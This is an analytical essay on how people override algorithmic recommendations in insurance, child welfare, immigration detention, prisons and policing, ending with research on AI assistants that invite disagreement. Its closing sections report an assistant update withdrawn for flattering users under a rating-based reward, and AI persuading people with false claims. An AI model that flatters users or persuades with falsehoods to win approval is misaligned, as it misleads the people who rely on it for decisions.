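Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges the company knows its model has a 90 percent error rate. The figure appears to rest on another allegation, made "upon information and belief" and without a source, that over 90 percent of challenged denials are reversed. The complaint also says only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but it cites a study of Affordable Care Act plans, a different kind of insurance. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90 percent claim, which it says appears to concern the whole Medicare Advantage market.

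Potter (2026) reports better figures for that market in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 denials, assuming that every appeal was decided correctly.

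| | Lawsuit's figures | Medicare Advantage in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | 9,600 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Share of all denials that could be wrong | 0.18% to 99.98% | 9.6% to 97.6% |

The ranges are wide because nobody reviewed most of the denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean the unreviewed denials were right more often than the reviewed ones. But some patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal or may not have known they could. The 2023 figures are still worrying, since insurers lost most of the reviewed cases. But they aren't an error rate for nH Predict, because they cover many insurers and concern approval before care begins, while the target concerned how long care lasted.

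Even a successful appeal might gain a patient only a few days. Gloria Bent won two appeals against naviHealth's decisions to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery, but lost a third days later. The morning after he came home, she couldn't wake him at first, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. A former case manager said naviHealth requested new records as soon as a patient won and almost always issued another denial. The company said it might deny coverage again because an obstacle to discharge had been removed, or because it disagreed with the appeal decision.

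naviHealth could have used reversed denials to find where its predictions were too short. Instead, former case managers said, supervisors treated appeals as a performance problem and told one case manager that her patients appealed too often.

### Medicare's rules and the Lokken lawsuit

Medicare's rules require insurers to consider each patient individually. In *Fox v. Bowen* in 1987, a judge ruled that nursing home patients have a right to have their need for daily physical therapy assessed individually rather than by blanket rules. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that from 2024 they must base decisions on the patient's own circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The agency told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but can't end care because of the prediction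 alone and must first have a qualified clinician reassess the patient.

These rules govern the reasons for each decision. A performance target is harder to detect because it can influence thousands of decisions without appearing as the reason for any of them.

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether the predictions were accurate.

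UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in its March *Order* (2026) and required the company to hand over coordinators' performance and disciplinary records. The company must also produce documents about whether it designed the model to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to produce the model's data or source code, which outsiders would probably need to test the model's accuracy.

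The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer adopted both together, the increase could have come from the model or from naviHealth's reviewers or policies.

In its September 2026 answer to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegation about the 1 percent target. The same allegation accuses the company of deliberately limiting employees' discretion and firing those who deviated. UnitedHealth didn't explain how its denial fits with its spokesperson's earlier description of the target. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given them until 31 December to ask for permission to do so and expected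 the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. But the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September told both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may be later.

### When a limit is meant to save money

Insurers can have good reasons to question long stays. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Staff from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran naviHealth, reported in 2022 that its approach saved an average of more than 20 percent per episode of care. Several former employees found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

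But a necessary extra day counted the same as a wasted one under the target. The insurer saved money by cutting either, while patients and their families bore most of the harm if care ended too early. The insurer's managers therefore had little financial reason to notice that the limit was too tight.

The threat of discipline also made it harder for the company to find out whether the model was accurate. If case managers stop asking for extensions for fear of losing their jobs, the company will see few disagreements with the model and may conclude that it is accurate. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that naviHealth fired her partly for missing the length-of-stay target, although she had also missed paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth said that it judges staff on many factors, including the quality of their work and, most importantly, how well they support the people they serve.

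The Kenyan clinics also pressed staff to follow a program more closely, but independent doctors checked whether care improved. naviHealth could have used the predicted date as a prompt to review the patient, then tracked how many people returned to hospital or won an appeal. A patient who went back to hospital on day 5 would count as a possible failure, instead of freeing 12 days for the case manager to use on another patient.

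## Public agencies: what staff did when the tool was wrong or changed

Staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania were freer to disagree with a score than naviHealth's case managers were. A software fault made it possible to check whether the hotline staff could tell when a score was wrong.

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores risk. It uses records such as past child welfare cases, criminal history and use of public services to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest result for any child in the case on either prediction. If a child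 scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decide against investigating if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been using some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family's file contained something else. Most scores were still right or close to it, but some were far off, and the mandatory label appeared on some cases that shouldn't have had it and was missing from others that should have. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the tool should have shown and compared this with what workers saw and did. They studied 11,802 referrals, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

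The workers did use the tool, and its score changed which families they investigated. Before the launch, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

But workers also overrode the mandatory label in 34 percent of the cases that carried it. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it in 43 percent. That difference is smaller than it may sound. The table supposes that 200 of 1,000 labels were mistaken and applies the study's two rates:

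| | Correct label | Mistaken label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 254 | 86 | 340 |
| Override rate | 32% | 43% | 34% |

On this assumption, three-quarters of the overrides would have gone against a correct label, and more than half of the mistaken labels would have led to an investigation. Some overrides of correct labels may still have been good decisions, because the score doesn't cover everything that matters. For instance, a worker might know that the county had investigated the same family a few weeks earlier.

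Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. For cases that should have received the mandatory label, the displayed score had almost no effect on whether workers investigated. They were just as likely to investigate when the removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

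The investigations suggest these decisions were sound. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. As with bail and lending, the county can't make the same check on families it didn't investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the original records. A family's history might have reached the algorithm as a zero, but it was correct in the database that the worker searched. This limits what we can learn from the study, because the workers had facts that the faulty score lacked, and a properly working score would have included many of them. The same workers might have been worse at spotting a mistake in how the model weighed those facts.

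### When the immigration tool stopped recommending release

The second natural experiment began with a deliberate change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people the government wants to deport. The law requires ICE to detain some of them, but officers can release others while their cases continue. Since 2013 a tool has rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and recommended what to do. Officers record whether they agree with the recommendation and give reasons if they don't. A supervisor makes the final decision.

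On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool was soon recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after that date. The people ICE arrests are unlikely to change much overnight, so a sudden jump in decisions probably comes from the software.

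Releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. If they had been judging each person independently, they would have made many more overrides to keep releasing the same kinds of people. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone.

Before the change, Hausman reports, the officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, were much more willing to override recommendations to detain.

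Hausman's study shows that a change in software changed ICE's detention decisions, much as a new recommendation changed bail decisions in Kentucky. But Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the missing release option from that of changes ICE made to the risk scores at the same time. The study also doesn't show how many of the people detained would have absconded or committed a crime if released.

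In February 2017 the new administration told ICE officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's risk. At ICE's New York office, the override rate for people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15 percent that month to almost 40 percent in May. It fell quickly in June, once the tool stopped recommending release. These figures come from Koulish and Evans (2020), *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, which analysed records that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained under freedom of information law.

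ICE has said it judges the tool by how often officers override it. According to Koulish and Evans, this gave the tool's designers a reason to make it agree with officers, and several earlier revisions had already made it harsher. Until February 2015, the New York office released 50 to 70 percent of people the tool rated low risk on both counts. After a revision that month, the office released 30 to 40 percent of them, and after June 2017, less than 5 percent.

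A serious weakness of an upper limit is that an agency can meet it by changing the tool, even if decisions get worse. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 low-risk people and staff detain 40 of them. The override rate is 40 percent, far above any limit described so far. The agency then changes the tool to recommend detaining all 100, and staff detain 95. The override rate drops to 5 percent, which would look like a solution to an agency that checked only the rate, but 55 more low-risk people are in detention.

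### Why one group corrected the tool and the other mostly didn't

Information beyond the score is part of the explanation, but ICE officers also had such information. They interviewed people about their health, family and similar matters, and could see their criminal and immigration records. They also knew that the tool had previously recommended releasing the kind of people it now recommended detaining. It is therefore hard to explain their behaviour by a lack of information.

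Experience may also have helped the call workers, who had learned to read the county's records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the launch would do as well. If they wouldn't, a county's overrides could be good for the first few years and then get worse as experienced staff left. But experience doesn't explain much about ICE, where officers had seen release recommendations until the day the recommendations stopped.

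The difference in supervision seems more important. A supervisor was involved at both agencies, but workers in Allegheny County still overrode a third of the mandatory labels. At ICE, supervisors reversed more of the officers' releases after the change, so officers had less reason to attempt one. Hausman suggests that officers may have rejected so few recommendations to detain because they lacked independence, since judges don't answer to a supervisor in the same way.

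The two changes also meant different things to staff. The wrong scores in Allegheny County were a mistake, so a worker who ignored one was doing what the county wanted. The ICE change put a policy into effect, so an officer who went along with it may have been obeying management rather than trusting the tool too much. The override rate doesn't show which reason applied, and the remedies differ, because training staff to question a tool won't help if their managers want them to follow it.

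In both agencies, staff found it easier to override the tool to be stricter than to be more lenient. The call workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high, and the ICE officers mostly overrode recommendations to release. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges that found a different pattern. When sentencing recommendations contained clerical errors, the judges tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh but to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

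### Poland: few changes to a system that staff disliked

Other agencies have had so few overrides that critics doubted whether staff were deciding anything. Between 2014 and 2019, every public job centre in Poland had to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Part of the information came from an interview in which a clerk chose from fixed answers on a computer, including 22 options for the person's main obstacle to finding work. GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, reports that each answer earned 0 to 8 points and that the total determined the profile.

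According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2 percent of people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. People in the third profile were offered little help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in it. Clerks could change the profile, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon found they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

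Staff can think a tool is poor and still accept almost everything it recommends, perhaps because changing a profile takes more effort than accepting it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted it changed. The abstract of *Profiling help for an unemployed person* describes profiling as having become routine.

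Clerks may also have influenced the profile before it appeared. A clerk who wanted someone to get more help could have recorded the person's answers in a way that made this more likely, and the system would have counted the clerk as agreeing with the profile. An override rate would not reflect this, just as it does not reflect the AI's earlier influence on recruiters.

Unemployed people had little protection if the clerk left their profile unchanged. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived them of a right of appeal. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government ended profiling in June 2019. The case was about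 data protection, so it didn't settle whether the profiles were accurate. There seems to be no published test of whether the clerks' few changes were correct.

### RisCanvi: 95 percent agreement in Catalan prisons

Catalonia has used a risk tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner about every six months, using a short form with 10 items or a full one with 43. The tool estimates the risk of violent reoffending, any reoffending, self-harm, violence in prison, and escape or failure to return from leave. These estimates inform decisions on leave and parole. About 100 staff, called validators, check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered.

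AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, as saying that the validators' risk level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is his estimate, not a published statistic, and it implies an override rate of 5 percent or less. It doesn't cover parole decisions, and staff and judges can still refuse parole to someone with a low risk level or grant it to someone with a high one.

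*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research for the Catalan government, found that the full version of the algorithm had given a high-risk rating to only 28 percent of the people who went on to reoffend violently, and to about 10 percent of those who didn't. The auditors explain that the government had set the cut-offs to avoid wrongly labelling people as high risk, which makes the algorithm miss more reoffenders. They trained a newer model that could identify roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the reoffenders without more false alarms.

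This means that there were mistakes for validators to find, and nobody knows how many they found. It doesn't mean that they should have changed most of the ratings they saw, because a rating can be reasonable even when the outcome doesn't match it. The audit tested only the algorithm's output. Comparing that output and the validators' final ratings with each other, and with what prisoners later did, would show whether the validators' changes helped.

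The closest thing to such a test is an experiment in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024). Participants, including members of the public, students and professionals who use RisCanvi at work, predicted who would return to prison within two years. They then saw the output of a machine learning version of the tool and could revise their answers. All groups became more accurate, and the professionals generally did best.

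*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites this experiment as support for letting trained professionals overrule the model. The experiment is good evidence that people judge better with the algorithm than without it. But to justify overrides, we would also need evidence that people with the algorithm do better than the algorithm alone.

Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers, writes that RisCanvi is useful for making decisions consistent, is about as accurate as human experts, and tends to be more lenient than they are. If so, staff who overrode it more often would probably keep more people in prison without predicting reoffending any better. The Catalan justice department still uses the tool and has told the newspaper Ara that it is working on recalibrating it.

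### VioGén: officers who may only raise the risk

Spain's interior ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to decide how much police protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and the system assigns one of several risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Each level comes with particular measures, such as regular checks or patrols. The officer can raise the level but can't lower it.

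Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, reports that officers change only about 5 percent of the levels, a figure from a 2022 audit by Eticas, an outside consultancy. Martínez Cristóbal blames heavy workloads and a requirement to write an extra report to justify each change. Officers also have reason to fear the consequences if they reject an official calculation and turn out to be wrong, whereas they can blame the system if they follow it.

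This explanation is plausible, but it fits VioGén less well than it fits RisCanvi. An officer who raises a woman's risk level gives her more protection, and is unlikely to face criticism if nothing then happens to her. Fear of blame should therefore encourage officers to raise levels. Paperwork and workload better explain why they don't do so more often.

Nor is 5 percent obviously too low. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reproduces results from an early study of 407 cases, which counted women who reported further violence within three months:

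| Risk level | Women | Reported further violence |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 211 | 3 |
| Low, medium or high | 196 | 17 |

Officers with perfect foresight would have had to raise the risk levels of only three women, fewer than 1 percent of the total, to give all 20 of these women at least a low risk level. At a rate of 5 percent, officers would raise the levels of about 20 women. But if they chose those 20 at random from the 211 women in the first row, they would most likely miss all three. There seems to be no public study of how well officers choose.

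The real need for overrides was probably larger. Some of the 17 women may have needed more protection than their level gave them, and women don't report every attack. Police protection may also have prevented some violence, which would make the original levels look too high. Martínez Garay and colleagues interviewed two police officers, who said that almost every item on the form requires the officer's own judgement, such as whether a man is exaggeratedly jealous, so, as in Poland, staff influence the recommendation before they can override it.

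The ban on lowering a level reflects the ministry's choice to accept many false alarms so that few women in danger go without protection. Martínez Garay and colleagues consider this reasonable for police protection, which restricts the accused man very little. They warn that it would be much harder to defend if judges used the same levels automatically to restrict his freedom. Spain still uses VioGén, under police instructions it revised in 2025.

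### How European law creates pressure for a minimum

The two Spanish rates are close to the prison guide's lower limit of 5 percent. European law sets no such minimum, but it gives agencies a reason to worry about very low rates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, and a separate directive sets a similar rule for police work.

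If a person's signature were enough to satisfy Article 22, an agency could avoid the article's restrictions by having a clerk approve every output. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the article has "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, because officially the prison administration makes the decision. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with joint guidelines, which said that a decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply a profile without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

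The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else, such as a bank, draws strongly on it to decide whether to make a contract. A low override rate would help prove that a bank drew strongly on the score.

An agency with no overrides would therefore struggle to show that its staff have real influence, and a few overrides would help its case. This effectively creates pressure for a lower limit, although neither the regulation nor the 2018 guidelines set one. The pressure could also do harm, because Polish clerks, for example, could have raised their override rate from under 1 percent to 5 percent by changing profiles at random. That would have made human involvement look more meaningful without helping anyone.

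Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. It doesn't set a minimum override rate either. Its only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

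As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most public-sector uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply. An agency with an older tool may therefore have years before it must follow Article 14, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

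Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the Spanish tools. Martínez Garay and colleagues read its definition of AI as requiring a system that can adapt after launch, which would exclude VioGén and RisCanvi in their current forms. But under the definition, a system "may" adapt, so a reading that doesn't require adaptation seems at least as natural. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats VioGén as likely to be high-risk, because the police use it to assess who may become a victim of crime.

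### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In a 2022 article, Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of such algorithms and made two objections. The first is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, since they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and often override it in the wrong cases. The second is that the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate. A government can answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

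Martínez Cristóbal makes a similar argument about Spain, calling human oversight a legitimising fiction when agencies don't protect staff who disagree. A clearer example is ICE, whose tool was changed so that it could no longer recommend release. An ICE spokesman told Vice (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*) that the tool could still leave the final decision to an officer. This was true, but releases had halved and supervisors were reversing more of the releases officers attempted.

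The Allegheny study is the best evidence against Green's first objection. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can protect families from its errors, and the call workers did so without knowing the tool was faulty. If the county had investigated families automatically according to the score, it would have missed many of the children whose scores were too low. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* likewise defends human discretion, provided that professionals are properly trained and have incentives to take care.

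Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that human overseers are unreliable but argues that institutions can be designed to allow for this. In Laux's account, democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Governments could do the same for the people who oversee AI, so that a single overworked clerk is not the only safeguard.

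These replies conflict less with Green's argument than they seem to, because Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review both before launch. Allegheny County could have offered the call workers' record as evidence, but only after the fault had happened. Catalonia would have had to find out whether its validators' changes were correct, for example with planted test cases, instead of relying on the fact that validators could make changes.

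## AI assistants: should they be trained to invite disagreement?

Most tools that public agencies use give staff a number or a label and leave them to decide whether to believe it. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can also discuss its recommendation, so its developer could train it to encourage people to question its advice. This might help people catch mistakes they would miss if they saw only a score, but it might also lead them to reject good advice.

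An assistant can invite disagreement in several ways. Suppose a caseworker asks one whether a family qualifies for housing support, and it concludes that the family does not. It could state its uncertainty, for example by saying it is about 70 percent sure. It could ask for the caseworker's view before giving its own. Or it could make the best case for granting the support.

### Stating uncertainty

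Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, although participants still accepted some. Impersonal phrases like "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

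Showing an AI's confidence as a percentage didn't help people in an earlier experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons. In one version, it also showed the percentage whenever it was unsure. People who saw the percentage did no better than people who saw only the reasons, even when the AI was wrong. A percentage may be easier to skip than a sentence that opens with doubt, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

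Even a reader who notices the percentage may not give it the right weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of an AI's probability estimates. The participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was very confident. If the AI admitted doubt, such people might work harder, but they might also treat the doubt as another excuse to prefer their own answer.

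### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would use AI advice better if something made them think first. They took the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt snap judgements. Some of their 199 participants had to choose a swap before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

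The AI was right about 75 percent of the meals. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate based on the other two.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed, probably because they also rejected more good advice. The estimated five-point loss on good advice is uncertain, since the overall difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

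The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that asking people for their own answer works better than making them wait. People found these designs more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A developer who trained an assistant on user ratings could therefore end up removing the features that help users catch the most mistakes.

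The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the share who got the whole swap right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Asking for the user's view first can also create false confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. One possible error is correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. For example, a caseworker might read an old payslip and decide that a family earns too much. If the assistant reads the same payslip and agrees, the caseworker may feel much surer, although neither has checked whether the payslip is current.

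### Asking what the assistant doesn't know

It may be more useful to ask whether the user knows something that the assistant doesn't. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had people predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. Participants tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked.

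Always splitting the difference between an algorithm's prediction and a person's is a mistake. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager expects 140. If the manager has heard about a nearby festival that the algorithm doesn't know about, the order should be close to 140. If the manager only has a hunch, the order should stay close to 100. Splitting the difference gives an order of 120, which is too few in the first case and too many in the second. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent.

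In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them. Prediction errors fell by 25 percent. In a third experiment, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, and errors fell by 34 percent.

An assistant could copy this by listing what it relied on and asking what is missing. In the housing case, it could say that it used the application form and three payslips, and ask whether the caseworker knows anything important that these documents leave out. A caseworker who has visited the family can mention that one of the parents has just lost their job. A caseworker with nothing to add can move on, whereas the general question "do you disagree?" gives them a reason to invent an objection. But these experiments involved numerical forecasts, so researchers would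 still need to test the question in conversations.

### Arguing against its own recommendation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check whether claims were true. Those who read an AI's explanation were about as accurate as those who used search results, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. The researchers then had the AI argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. People who read both sides were less likely to make a mistake by following the AI, but they did no better overall than people who used search results.

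An assistant can also be persuasive whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and several groups of people, including champion debaters, changed opinions on British policy issues in conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

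The AI seemed to win by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. People barely noticed when a speaker made more false claims. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up was only 0.05.

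Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade people on questions with no agreed right answer. A nurse or loan officer who can check a recommendation against the facts of a case may be harder to persuade, though the doctors in Pakistan who followed planted errors also had the facts of a case to check. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months, but people at work usually act on advice straight away, before its effect has time to fade.

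So an assistant that argues at length for or against its own recommendation could overwhelm a user who had correctly judged whether to accept it. A short counter-argument with one or two points that the user can check seems safer, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

### When an invitation does more harm than good

An invitation to disagree helps when the assistant is wrong and hurts when it is right, so its value depends on how often each happens. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is right. Let a be how much the invitation raises the chance that the user corrects a wrong recommendation, and b how much it raises the chance that the user rejects a right one. If both mistakes do equal harm, the assistant should invite disagreement only when

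(1 − p) × a > p × b

In the meal experiment, thinking first raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. The table applies these figures to 1,000 recommendations from assistants of different accuracy.

| Assistant is right | Extra mistakes corrected | Extra good advice rejected | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
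| 75% of the time | 47.5 | 37.5 | +10 |
| 90% | 19 | 45 | −26 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 47.5 | −38 |
| 99% | 1.9 | 49.5 | −47.6 |

With these figures, inviting disagreement stops helping once the assistant is right more than about 79 percent of the time. This is the most serious argument against training assistants to invite disagreement on everything, because a better assistant gives users more good advice to reject. The threshold is only a rough guide, because users might learn to trust a better assistant and reject less of its good advice, and the five-point loss is uncertain.

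Inviting disagreement more often can also be justified when accepting a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one. For the assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, the extra invitations are worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does more than five times as much harm. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but probably not of a restaurant booking.

The assistant can avoid much of the damage by choosing when to invite disagreement. Suppose it is right about 950 of 1,000 recommendations and invites disagreement only on the 100 it is least confident about. If those include 35 of its 50 mistakes, users correct 6.7 more mistakes and reject 3.3 more good recommendations, a small improvement. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 100 will include only about five mistakes, and users will correct one more mistake and reject 4.8 more good recommendations.

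Good confidence estimates are therefore more useful than frequent invitations to disagree. An assistant is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Its confidence also has to be lower when it is wrong than when it is right. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show users which answers to check.

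Leading models differ greatly on a related test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model guesses at factual questions it can't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11 and 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. When a model guesses, users may get no warning, and a rule that tells it to invite disagreement when unsure may not be triggered.

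The test covers factual questions, so it doesn't show how well calibrated these models are about a loan or a diagnosis. A low rate also doesn't mean a model is accurate, because a model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often.

Even well-chosen invitations take time. A 30-second pause before each of 1,000 recommendations adds more than eight hours of waiting. People may also stop reading an invitation that appears under every answer, as prescribers seemed to do with frequent kidney alerts. Users who accept every invitation may disagree too much, and excessive disagreement made decisions worse in the experiment with loan evaluators.

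### Rewarding good decisions instead of approval

Developers train assistants partly with rewards, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely. If the scores come from users' ratings, the assistant can learn to please people even when this leads them to make worse decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

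Consider a user who proposes a bad plan. The figures here are invented:

| Assistant's response | Users who rate it highly | Users who switch to a better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 90% | 0% |
| Explains the problem | 60% | 40% |

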